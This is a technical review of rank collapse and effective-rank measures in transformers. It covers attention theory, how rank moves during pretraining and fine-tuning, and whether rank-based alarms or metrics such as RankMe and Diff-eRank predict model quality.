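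A causal mask, which hides later tokens, changes the first result. If each token attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it, the new vectors are (7, 3), (5, 1), (5.33, 0.67) and (5, 1), which still have rank 2.

### Why stacked attention layers make tokens alike

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a network made only of attention layers can lose rank extremely fast with depth. They measured how far the hidden-state matrix is from the nearest matrix with identical rows. If this distance is r before a layer with one head, then afterwards it is at most

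c × r³

where c grows with the size of the query, key and value matrices.

If the tokens differ by about r, their rows of attention weights differ by only about r², because two rows can differ only when both the queries and the keys vary. These weights then average tokens that also differ by about r, so the outputs differ by about r³.

With c = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the upper limit on the distance is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Halving the distance at each layer would leave it at 0.0625 after three. Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth (3, 9, 27 and so on).

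The limit shrinks only if r√c is below 1. With c = 1 and a starting distance of r = 2, it rises to 8 after one layer, so it doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks. In experiments, however, networks without residual connections collapsed under a much wider range of conditions than the theorem covers.

### Residual connections and feed-forward blocks

The theorem leaves out residual connections and feed-forward blocks. With residual connections, the output of a stack of attention layers is a sum over many paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or skips attention. The path that skips every layer carries the original embeddings unchanged.

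Dong and colleagues isolated paths of different lengths in small trained transformers. Paths through a single attention layer recalled memorised labels with more than 80% accuracy and sorted letters with more than 60% accuracy, while long paths did little better than guessing.

Their proof about residual connections shows only that some choices of parameters avoid collapse at any depth. The simplest of these sets the value matrices to zero, so attention does nothing. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, states the stronger theorem that adding attention's output to the residual stream raises the rank of almost every hidden-state matrix that is below full rank.

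But "almost every" allows exceptions that have zero probability among all matrices, and matrices below full rank already have zero probability. As stated, the theorem might therefore not cover any case of interest. Identical tokens are one exception, because the average of identical value vectors is the same whatever the weights. These tokens stay identical with or without a residual connection.

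In Cirrincione's experiment on BERT-base, the average rank of the hidden states was still 63.7 at layer 12, but without residual connections it fell from 64 to 1 by layer 6. Dong and colleagues also saw rank collapse rapidly when they removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet.

Feed-forward blocks did not seem to slow collapse in those three models, although in theory they can do so by stretching the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues caution that removing residual connections gives trained feed-forward blocks inputs very different from those they were trained on, so the test may understate their effect. Cirrincione argues that the essential role of feed-forward blocks is to create nonlinear features and that they are not needed to prevent collapse.

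Hofmann and Mäder weakened the residual connection during training and found that rank collapse is harder to reverse than to cause. Collapse began when the connection fell to 2–3% of its normal strength. When they gradually restored the connection, the rank recovered only once the connection reached 25–97% of normal strength in their 12-layer networks and full strength in their 24-layer ones.

When all tokens are alike, changing where a token attends barely changes the output, so the gradient that training uses to adjust the query and key weights almost vanishes. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, this gradient was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy networks. Extra loss terms that rewarded a higher rank never repaired the collapse.

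### How fast similarity grows in an untrained network

In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) derived how the average cosine similarity between tokens changes from layer to layer at the start of training. In long texts, small query and key weights make attention nearly uniform, so every token receives almost the same update.

The table applies their rules to 12 attention layers without feed-forward blocks. The tokens start with a similarity of 0.1, and the value matrices preserve length on average.

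| Design | Similarity after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| No residual connection | 1 (from the first layer) |
| Residual connection, normalisation after each addition | 0.998 |
| Residual connection, normalisation before each attention block | 0.89 |
| Residual connection, normalisation after each addition, updates divided by √12 | 0.23 |

Normalising before each block slows the rise because the residual stream grows while the updates stay the same size. Giorlandino and Goldt found the same advantage when they included feed-forward blocks. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) proposes dividing updates by the square root of the number of layers to prevent collapse. It also finds that dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training, prevents collapse.

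In the designs with a residual connection, tokens become more similar only because each receives the same added vector. Adding this vector leaves the covariance effective rank unchanged. The higher similarity can still cause problems, because after normalisation the differences between tokens are small compared with the part they share.

### Normalisation and masks

Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse, but their argument assumes that it rescales every token in the same way. It actually divides each token by that token's own standard deviation. Cirrincione proves that normalisation preserves the exact rank of the differences between tokens under mild conditions. However, tokens can approach a single direction without their exact rank falling, so the proof does not settle whether normalisation affects rank collapse.

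Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that whether tokens converge depends on the value matrices. Tokens still converge under broad conditions if these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, but other value matrices can keep them apart.

In the two-token example, the first token attends only to itself and the second splits its attention evenly between the two. The value matrix turns (a, b) into (a, wa + b), and normalisation then rescales each vector to length 1. With w = 2, the first token can settle at (0, 1) and the second at (−0.5, −0.87). Attending to the first token adds to the second token's second coordinate, the value matrix cancels that addition, and normalisation restores the length lost in averaging. In simulations of larger cases, relatively few starting points led to such stable arrangements.

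Wu and colleagues also proved that masks alone don't prevent collapse in networks without normalisation or residual connections. Collapse still occurs if every token can attend, directly or through other tokens, to the same token. Under a causal mask, this is the first token.

Local attention masks slow rank collapse. If each token can attend only to itself and the one before it, information from the first token needs 127 layers to reach the last token of a 128-token text. Giorlandino and Goldt add that collapse in causal models appears only among later tokens, because early tokens average over too few others.

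### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Giorlandino and Goldt trace rank collapse and entropy collapse to the size of the initial query and key weights. If the weights are too small, attention is nearly uniform and the tokens' hidden states become alike, which is rank collapse. If the weights are too large, the result is entropy collapse, where each token attends to a few others determined by the random weights, and this is hard to undo in training. Residual connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. A 60-layer BERT-style model failed to train both when the initial weights were too small and when they were too large.

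For normalised tokens with an average similarity of ρ, the boundary in very long texts is at a weight scale of

β = √(2 / (1 − ρ))

Above this boundary, one attention layer changes the similarity to

ρ / (1 − √(2(1 − ρ)) / β)

Giorlandino and Goldt describe this regime as preserving the variety of the tokens, but their formula implies that it often only delays collapse. Tokens stay perpendicular only if they start that way. With β = 4, similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.84, 0.98 and then 1 over four layers of attention and normalisation without residual connections.

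Low entropy therefore doesn't prevent rank from falling. Trained heads can also all attend to the same token, as in the second attention table, a pattern that random weights are unlikely to produce.

### Rank loss in longer texts

*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) identified a separate effect, rank collapse in width, which occurs within a single attention layer as the text gets longer. With random weights, each token averages over more tokens, so the averages become similar. The paper's theorem, which assumes perpendicular input tokens, shows that the attention table's largest singular value approaches 1 while the second largest shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for a text of T tokens. The measured rank also fell towards 1 in untrained models from the BERT family.

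How severe this looks depends on the measure. Nait Saada and colleagues compute stable rank from the matrix of dot products between tokens, which squares the singular values of the hidden states. Suppose the hidden states of 1,000 tokens have one singular value equal to 1 and 999 equal to 1/√1,000. The stable rank is 1.001 for the dot products and 2.0 for the hidden states, but the effective rank computed from the hidden states' singular values is 927.

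One remedy for rank collapse is to subtract uniform attention from the attention matrix, which removes the shared average much as centring does. The stable rank then grows in proportion to the length of the text. The collapse therefore occurs mostly because a shared average dominates, and many weaker directions survive.

The remedy slows rank collapse with depth but doesn't stop it. Rank fell even when each token attended only to itself, because multiplying by successive random value matrices makes the singular values increasingly uneven.

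### What happens in trained models

The theory suggests that residual connections should keep ordinary trained transformers from collapsing completely, but that their tokens may still come to share a direction. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models, where the hidden states kept full rank while the cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth.

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports an extreme case in which the most common similarity between tokens was 1 at layers 12 and 24 of a GPT-2 Medium model trained on Wikipedia text. A modified attention block that carries scores from one layer to the next lowered similarity and improved perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61. The lower similarity may not have caused the improvement, and outlier dimensions could explain part of the original similarity.

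Trained attention is also far from the uniform pattern that many of the proofs assume. In Hofmann and Mäder's healthy networks, normalised attention entropy was 0.65–0.69, compared with 0.94–0.99 in the collapsed ones.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the updates that attention adds to the residual stream in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models. The singular-value effective rank of these updates was about 60% of the hidden size, compared with about 90% for both the feed-forward updates and the residual stream. So attention can make low-rank updates to a stream that remains high-rank.

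Averaging over tokens is one cause of the attention update's low rank, but Wang and colleagues traced much of it to the output projection, the matrix that combines the heads' results. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the directions in the attention update were enough to recover 99% of the performance lost by removing the update. The same recovery for the feed-forward update took 95% of its directions.

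These measurements pool 10 million vectors from many texts, so they can't show whether the tokens within one text are alike. Wang and colleagues also excluded vectors of unusual length, which probably removed the massive activations behind much of the compression valley.

### A rank prediction that failed on natural text

Yoon (2026), in *The Entropic Bound for Transformers*, asked whether a task requires a minimum attention rank that researchers could predict from its data. This is the rank of the combined query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, not the rank of the hidden states.

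In the controlled tests, a "teacher" attention layer with a known rank between 1 and 8 generated the correct outputs, and a "student" layer learned to reproduce them. Students whose rank was one too low made clearly larger errors, while those with the right rank did as well as the noise in the data allowed. Students with no rank limit ended up with an effective rank close to the teacher's rank. For example, it averaged 8.15 for a softmax teacher of rank 8.

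Predicting the rank before training was harder. The predictions worked well for attention without softmax. With softmax, counting nonzero directions gave 17–23 regardless of the true rank, and the effective-rank estimates were only approximate.

Yoon then trained two-layer character-level models on six kinds of text: English prose, Shakespeare, Python code, Linux source code, JSON data and music notation. The predicted rank did not match the measured rank (correlation −0.27). Yoon stresses that the correlation has the wrong sign, but with only six kinds of text, a correlation this weak is hard to distinguish from zero. Repeated training runs gave similar ranks, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the mismatch.

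Measured rank correlated more strongly with the final loss (−0.79), with higher ranks where the loss was lower. Yoon takes this to mean that rank reflects how well training has gone. Rank could instead reflect the text itself, since JSON is easier to predict than prose even for a fully trained model.

Measuring the rank of the attention tables directly did not help, because it varied little between kinds of text. Yoon suggests that patterns common to all the models, such as attending to nearby tokens or to an attention sink, outweigh those specific to the text. The teacher tasks avoid this problem because attention of a known rank generates the answers, whereas natural text may have no such rank to recover.

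## How rank moves during pretraining and fine-tuning

In the language models that researchers have followed through pretraining, rank falls, rises and falls again while the loss keeps improving. We might expect it to move steadily in one direction if it reflects how well training has gone, as Yoon suggests. Fine-tuning can raise or lower rank, and in one experiment the most badly damaged model had the highest rank.

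### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked rank through the pretraining of two families of open models, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They used published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intermediate training steps. For each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens through the model, took the last token's hidden state after the last layer, and computed the covariance effective rank of these states.

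| Name of the phase | Rank | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | falls quickly | the learning rate ramped up, and the model produced repetitive text |
| Entropy-seeking | rises two- to threefold | predictions increasingly matched short phrases in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | falls again | this match levelled off, and accuracy on factual questions rose sharply |

The same pattern appeared in middle layers and with other datasets, text lengths and numbers of texts. There may be more than three phases, because the rank of OLMo-2-7B seemed to start another rise and fall late in training.

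After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B continued a sentence about a ship at sea by repeating the word "dark" over and over. A model at this stage may have learned little beyond which words are common. If so, it would make similar predictions after every text, which could explain why its last hidden states vary in so few directions.

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same fall, rise and late fall in Pythia-1.4B using a different measure, the participation ratio of the tokens within each of 96 long documents. They measured it at 19 checkpoints in the deeper half of the layers. They removed the first 16 tokens of each document and any unusually long vectors, so massive activations are unlikely to explain the pattern. Variety within texts and variety between texts therefore followed a similar course, but both measurements come from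 the same published training run.

The late fall in rank may not happen in every model. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how much information representations keep about their input, and also finds that OLMo2 7B first expands its representations and then slowly compresses them. But models with fewer than 7 billion parameters had difficulty compressing theirs late in training. Li and colleagues saw a late fall in rank in much smaller models, so the result for small models may depend on the measure.

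### An untrained network can have a high rank

The starting rank helps explain the first fall. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, one starting from the pretrained language model and the other from random parameters. They turned each value in a series into one of 1,024 tokens so that both copies could process it like text.

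The table shows the covariance effective rank, averaged over all 28 layers. The researchers left out the first position to avoid the attention sink.

| Starting point | Input | Rank at the start | Rank after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | time series | about 440 | about 10 within 500 steps |
| Pretrained on text | time series | about 50 | about 27 |
| Pretrained on text | ordinary text | about 165 | about 25 |

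The untrained, random network had by far the highest rank. Random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network that assigns a random vector to each token and hardly mixes them has hidden states that are varied but carry no learned structure.

Rank then fell as the forecasts improved. The pretrained copy started with a much lower rank, and the random copy needed about 6.8 times as many steps to reach the same forecasting error. During the same training, the pretrained copy's rank also fell on ordinary text, but there its predictions got worse because it was forgetting language.

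The averages also don't show how the layers differed. Rank fell in nearly every layer of the random copy, while in the pretrained copy it fell in early and late layers but rose in the middle ones, roughly layers 8 to 17. Roger and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning reuses circuitry in the middle of the model. They tested one model with one random seed, so we don't know how much these figures vary between runs.

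An untrained network can have a low or high rank. Song and colleagues made 156 untrained networks by replacing the parameters inside the blocks of eight trained models with random numbers of different sizes. Small parameters mostly led to few dimensions within each document, and large ones to many. By the deeper layers, 58 networks had moved to the low-dimensional side and 90 to the high-dimensional side. The other eight were in between, as were all eight trained models, which had a typical participation ratio of 117.

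Pythia-1.4B was also in this middle region before its first training step, although its hidden states changed from layer to layer much as they do in other untrained networks. A single measurement of rank therefore can't show whether a model has been trained, even when the value looks normal.

### Memorisation and question answering

To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model. This model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token by counting which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so the ∞-gram model mostly captures which words tend to follow short phrases.

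The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models assign to the answers. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, this score rose with effective rank, peaked towards the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, the multiple-choice science test, improved during both the rise and the later fall in rank. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer and then climbed steeply at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came while rank was falling. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn short phrases while rank rises and learn to use longer contexts while it falls.

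Another, simpler difference between the two tests is that in TriviaQA the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. If an answer has three tokens and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it produces the whole answer 12.5% of the time. At 90% per token, it succeeds 73% of the time. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a late jump in correct answers. The researchers did not vary how much context the models could use, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

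### Coincidence in time

Li and colleagues report the correlation between SciQ accuracy and rank across checkpoints for six models, and it is negative in all of them (−0.62 to −0.89). But accuracy also rose during the expanding phase, when rank was rising, so the sign of the overall correlation depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. A model can also reach the same rank twice, once as rank rises and once as it falls, with very different abilities each time.

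Almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. If rank falls by 10 and accuracy rises by one point at each of 20 checkpoints, the correlation is −1, even if neither affects the other. The learning rate also changes steadily. It ramps up during the first fall in rank and declines for most of the remaining training, so it could contribute to the changes in rank. Training the same model with different learning-rate schedules would help to show whether it does.

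Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational". To show that compression improves question answering, researchers would have to prevent or reverse it while keeping the data and the amount of training the same. Even that might not be conclusive, because any method of controlling rank could affect learning in other ways.

### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues also looked for a cause in a model simple enough to analyse. The model multiplies each input by a matrix to get a short feature vector, multiplies that vector by a second matrix to get a score for each class, and applies softmax. The classes stand in for vocabulary tokens. The researchers trained the model with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

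The toy model goes through similar phases. It separates the most common classes first, while the directions of its features and output weights line up. The features then spread out, which raises the effective rank as the model becomes more confident about common classes. Finally, it learns the rare classes, and the rank falls because the model has too few feature dimensions to give each class its own direction and reuses the existing ones.

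Part of the explanation is that strong directions tend to grow faster. Under the paper's assumptions, the size of the change in the i-th singular value σᵢ at each moment is

η × |gᵢ| × σᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ describes how well the current prediction errors line up with that direction. A direction that is twice as strong therefore grows by twice as much if g is equal.

This proportional growth alone can't lower the effective rank. If singular values of 2 and 1 both grow by 50%, they become 3 and 1.5, and their shares stay the same. The rank falls only if g is also larger for the stronger direction. If the stronger direction grows by 50% and the weaker one by 10%, the values become 3 and 1.1, and the effective rank computed from their squares drops from 1.65 to 1.44. In the simulation, the stronger direction did start to grow proportionally faster after about 200 steps.

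In control experiments, the rank kept rising instead of falling at the end when either all classes were equally common or the features had enough dimensions. When mean squared error replaced cross-entropy, the rank rose quickly and then levelled off, again without the final fall.

The paper describes the shortage of dimensions as having fewer dimensions than classes, which isn't quite right, since its control without a shortage has three dimensions and four classes. Three are enough because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, which therefore depends on only three independent differences between the four scores.

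Real language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size. But the toy model has no attention or nonlinear layers, and its inputs are perpendicular, so learning one example does not directly interfere with another. The controls establish what produces compression in the toy model and make the same cause plausible in transformers, but nobody has yet reported equivalent controls for transformers.

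### Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues followed rank through three such stages of Tülu 3.1 8B, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, steadily raised the rank.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised it further.
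3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it earns rewards for answers that a program can check, steadily lowered it.

The researchers point out that the DPO loss has the same form as contrastive losses, which raise the rank of image models by pushing the vectors of different pictures apart. The resemblance is only partial, because DPO contrasts the probabilities of two answers and does not directly push hidden states apart.

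They link the higher rank after supervised tuning to overfitting. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on either the larger or the smaller of two sets of conversations. When they trained on the larger set, starting from later checkpoints improved the loss on that set but slightly worsened it on the smaller one. When another language model compared the two fine-tuned versions, the win rate of the version trained on the larger set fell from 14% to 9%.

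The base model's rank increased over the same checkpoints, but so did the amount of pretraining, which may itself have made the model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data. The win rate is also ambiguous, because a version's win rate can fall if it got worse or if its opponent got better.

For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from math problems that the models attempted many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than the DPO model at k = 16 but lower at k = 256.

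| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@16 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 1% | 35% | 96% |
| After | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but it no longer solves problem B, which it occasionally solved before. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank helps a model explore different solutions. But narrower answers could also cause the lower rank. Rewarding successful answers makes them more likely at the expense of others, and a model that predicts a narrower range of tokens may need less variety in its last hidden states.

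A single sequence of training stages can't isolate the effect of each method, because the data changed along with the method and each stage started from the model the previous one produced. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the same warning about its own comparison of OLMo-2-7B's public checkpoints. It also reports that over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, another model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the amount of that information a trained classifier could recover from the hidden states showed no clear trend. So a model's answers can get worse without a detectable loss of the relevant information inside it.

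A change in the rank of hidden states does not imply that the parameters have changed rank. *GRRR* (2026) examined 29 cases of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning and found that training hardly changed the singular values of the weight matrices. It mainly changed which directions the matrices amplified.

That alone can change the effective rank of the output. Suppose the hidden states have variances of 1 and 16 along two coordinates. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second gives variances of 4 and 4, with an effective rank of 2. A matrix that halves the first and doubles the second has the same singular values but gives variances of 0.25 and 64, with an effective rank of 1.03.

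### Damage that raises the rank

Wang tested whether rank could warn developers that fine-tuning was harming a model. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, sometimes making deliberate mistakes. He trained each version for 1,000 steps with three random seeds, which control random choices in training such as the order of the examples.

He measured loss and rank on the same 256 held-out texts throughout, rescaling all token vectors to equal length. The table shows last-layer averages over the three runs.

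| Training | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank | Singular-value effective rank, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| Only one type of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |
| Learning rate 15 times too high | 3.15 | 183 | below normal |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |

Repeating eight examples did the most damage. Loss on the held-out texts rose from 2.53 to 4.43 nats, an increase in perplexity from about 13 to 84. Yet both forms of effective rank were far higher than after normal training in all three runs, so a developer who expected damage to lower the rank would have judged this model the healthiest.

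The hidden states of this model became more spread out during training. Total variance rose from 650 to 820, while variance along the leading direction fell from 85 to 75. That direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%, and the rest of the variance was spread over many weaker directions. Average cosine similarity between tokens fell from about 0.37 to 0.20. Wang doesn't explain why memorising a few examples has this effect on other texts, but the high rank of random networks also shows that varied hidden states need not be useful.

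The excessive learning rate instead lowered the centred singular-value effective rank and the 95%-energy rank, as the usual view of damage predicts. The covariance effective rank was slightly higher than normal, but Wang considers the difference too small to draw a conclusion from, given the variation between runs. Without centring, the singular-value effective rank rose in some runs and fell in others.

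Average cosine similarity was lower than normal in all three altered versions, and it was the only measure that moved the same way in all of them. But one of these, the model trained on only one type of question, had a loss just 2% higher than normal, so low similarity doesn't prove serious damage.

These results also show that supervised tuning does not always raise rank. Normal training on Dolly, which is supervised tuning, lowered the covariance effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B from 192 to 175, whereas Li and colleagues used the same formula and found a rise in Tülu. The two studies used different models and training data, and Wang measured all tokens while Li and colleagues measured only last tokens. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

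### Testing rank as an alarm

An alarm has to go off when training goes wrong, stay silent when it doesn't, and preferably react before simpler signals do. Wang tested all of this with runs that shared a healthy beginning. For each of three seeds, he trained the model normally for 300 steps and saved it. He then made four copies and trained each for another 600 steps:

- one continued normally
- one used the excessive learning rate
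- one repeated the eight examples
- one switched to mathematics problems, with a learning rate eight times as high as normal

Because the copies were identical at the moment they split, any difference between them must come from what happened afterwards.

The alarm watched five measures, including the covariance effective rank, the centred singular-value effective rank and average cosine similarity. It looked for both rises and falls, which makes ten tests. Each test adds up evidence over time, so that a small lasting change can trigger it. If z is how far the latest measurement lies from its normal value, in standard deviations and in the direction being tested, the new score is

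S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Consecutive readings of 0.4, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 give scores of 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.5. The alarm goes off as soon as any of the ten scores passes its threshold.

Wang set the normal values and thresholds using the healthy runs of two seeds and tested the alarm on the third, rotating the seeds so that each served once as the test. He compared this alarm with one based on the loss on the same held-out texts, which triggered when the loss exceeded its normal average by three standard deviations. Computing the loss requires no human labels, because the right answer is the next token in the text.

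| Training after the split | Steps until the rank alarm | Steps until the loss signal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 | 10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| Mathematics | 20–60 | 10 |
| Normal | 60, 450 and 460 (false alarms) | none |

The rank alarm detected all nine harmful runs within 60 steps, but it came before the loss signal in only one, by one 10-step measurement interval. It tied with the loss signal in two runs and came later in six. Watching rank therefore gives almost no earlier warning to anyone who can measure the loss on held-out text.

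The alarm eventually went off in every run, including all three healthy ones. In most healthy runs it went off later than in any harmful run, but the earliest false alarm came after 60 steps, the same as the slowest correct one.

The false alarms occurred because healthy runs differ slightly from one another, and two are too few to show how much a third may differ. To keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5% with ten tests, Wang wanted a rate of at most 0.5% for each, but with two healthy runs the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. After seeing the results, he tried measuring changes from the moment of the split, which removed one of the three false alarms.

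The loss signal was very sensitive because healthy runs had almost identical losses. In the mathematics runs, the loss on Dolly took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.3 nats above normal, long after both signals had triggered. The rank signal therefore triggered well before substantial damage, but the loss signal triggered sooner.

Rank was more useful for telling kinds of damage apart. Repeating examples triggered the test for a rise in the centred singular-value effective rank within 30 steps and never the test for a fall. The excessive learning rate triggered the fall test first. The mathematics runs were less clear, since only two of the three triggered the fall test, and their rank ended slightly higher than it started.

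In the mathematics runs, loss on Dolly rose from 2.58 to 2.98, but loss on unseen mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, so "damage" describes only part of what happened. The alarm correctly detected that the model was changing, but whether the change was worthwhile depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

### One run counts as one observation

In the first experiment, Wang took measurements every 25 steps, or about 40 times in each 1,000-step run. Three runs of each kind still provide only three independent observations, because consecutive checkpoints share nearly all their training. In the runs with repeated examples, every measure had levelled off by step 200, so later measurements mostly repeat what earlier ones had found.

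The estimated uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so treating 40 checkpoints as independent would make it about six times too small. More importantly, you can't tell from one run's checkpoints, however many there are, how a run with another seed would have turned out. Wang therefore compared only the endpoints of runs and judged the differences against the variation between seeds.

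The same standard weakens some of the evidence on pretraining. Li and colleagues report p-values as small as 0.0000002 for the correlation between rank and SciQ accuracy in a Pythia model. These values match a calculation that treats about 20 checkpoints as independent, although the checkpoints all come from one run. The error bars on the rank curves show variation between samples of text, not between training runs, because Li and colleagues could not afford to pretrain several copies of each model.

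The finding that pretraining has phases has broader support than the post-training results, which come from a single sequence of stages. The phases appear in several models from two families, but the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so they are not fully independent tests.

Wang's evidence is also limited, since all of it comes from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only one kind of damage clearly raised the rank. That damage came from training on eight examples for 1,000 steps, which few developers would do. This reliable exception disproves the rule that damage always lowers rank, but the experiment can't show how often rank rises in realistic failures or in larger models.

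Setting a trustworthy alarm would take many more healthy runs. A developer would need 59 consecutive healthy runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of healthy runs trigger it. For Qwen3-0.6B, those runs would take roughly a day on one graphics card. A large model would need far more computing time, and the small model's thresholds might not apply to it.

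## Do the measures predict how good a model is?

Effective rank can help choose between training runs that use the same method, but it is unreliable for comparing models trained in different ways. For language models, the loss on new text is a simpler alternative that also needs no human labels.

### RankMe's record with image models

Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for image models that learn without labels. These models are trained to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. Their training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the vectors, so developers usually choose settings, such as the learning rate, by training a linear classifier on each model's vectors for labelled pictures and comparing the accuracies.

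To find out whether rank could replace the labels, the researchers trained 110 models using five methods. Within a method, models with a higher rank were generally more accurate. For each of nine settings, they then picked the value that gave the highest rank. Choosing by rank instead of labels lowered accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and by at most 1.3 points. On other datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 3.0.

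A high rank did not guarantee high accuracy. On a set of car photographs, for example, the most accurate model trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient, and argue that a linear classifier can't create directions that its input lacks.

In this argument, low rank limits how closely the classifier's scores can match the correct labels in squared error, but it doesn't strictly limit accuracy. Suppose every picture of a class has the same vector, and the vectors for 1,000 classes are evenly spaced around a circle. The rank is only 2, but a straight line can separate each class from all the others, so a linear classifier can get every picture right. The case for RankMe therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theory.

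Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) tested RankMe on a harder comparison, between pretrained image classifiers of many designs that had learned from labels. RankMe did not predict accuracy among more than 30 models measured on training images, or among more than 1,000 measured on validation images. Dividing it by the number of dimensions didn't help.

Stable rank correlated with accuracy in both groups. Several other measures, including the power-law decay exponent, did so only in the smaller group. These results don't contradict those of Garrido and colleagues, who advised against comparing models trained with different methods.

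### Diff-eRank counts a fall in rank as progress

In *Diff-eRank*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that gives language models a higher score for a lower rank after training. They reason that an untrained network's hidden states are close to random, and that training removes this noise. For each text, they centre the last-layer hidden states of its tokens, scale them to equal length and compute the effective rank of their covariance matrix. Diff-eRank is the untrained model's rank minus the trained model's, so a fall from 60 to 20 gives a score of 40.

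They tested it on OPT models of five sizes. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

| Parameters | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank | PIQA accuracy | PIQA Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.6% | 1.41 | 61.9% | 4.65 |
| 1.3 billion | 33.2% | 2.14 | 71.4% | 6.29 |
| 2.7 billion | 37.0% | 2.34 | 73.3% | 6.77 |
| 6.7 billion | 36.0% | 2.28 | 75.6% | 6.95 |
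| 13 billion | 36.6% | 3.03 | 76.7% | 7.27 |

The rank correlation between Diff-eRank and accuracy is 0.9 on OpenBookQA and 1 on PIQA. But the correlations between parameter count and accuracy are similar, at 0.7 and 1. With only five models, all from one family, we can't tell whether Diff-eRank provides any information that model size doesn't.

Size can also affect the score directly, because wider networks start with a higher rank. For 300 tokens with random vectors, the covariance effective rank is about 247 with 768 coordinates, as in the smallest OPT model, and about 291 with 5,120, as in the largest. If both models reached the same rank after training, the larger one would still score about 44 points higher. For a text of 20 tokens, the difference would be only about 0.2, so this effect matters mainly for long texts.

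A fall in effective rank doesn't have to mean a model has discarded anything, either. Suppose 100 directions have equal variance, and training adds another direction that holds half of the total variance. The covariance effective rank falls from 100 to 20, even though the original 100 directions are all still there. An outlier dimension can have this effect if its value varies between tokens, so some of a model's apparent compression may be anisotropy.

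### 108 small models with different training settings

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models similar to OLMo, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. They varied the amount of training text, the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the weight decay and the learning rate.

The researchers' main measure is the singular-value effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a percentage of its maximum. This describes the model's parameters, not its hidden states, which they analysed separately.

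Models with a lower loss tended to have a higher-rank unembedding matrix, but there were many exceptions. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank varied from 40% to 80%, which the training settings help to explain.

| Change in training | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises again |
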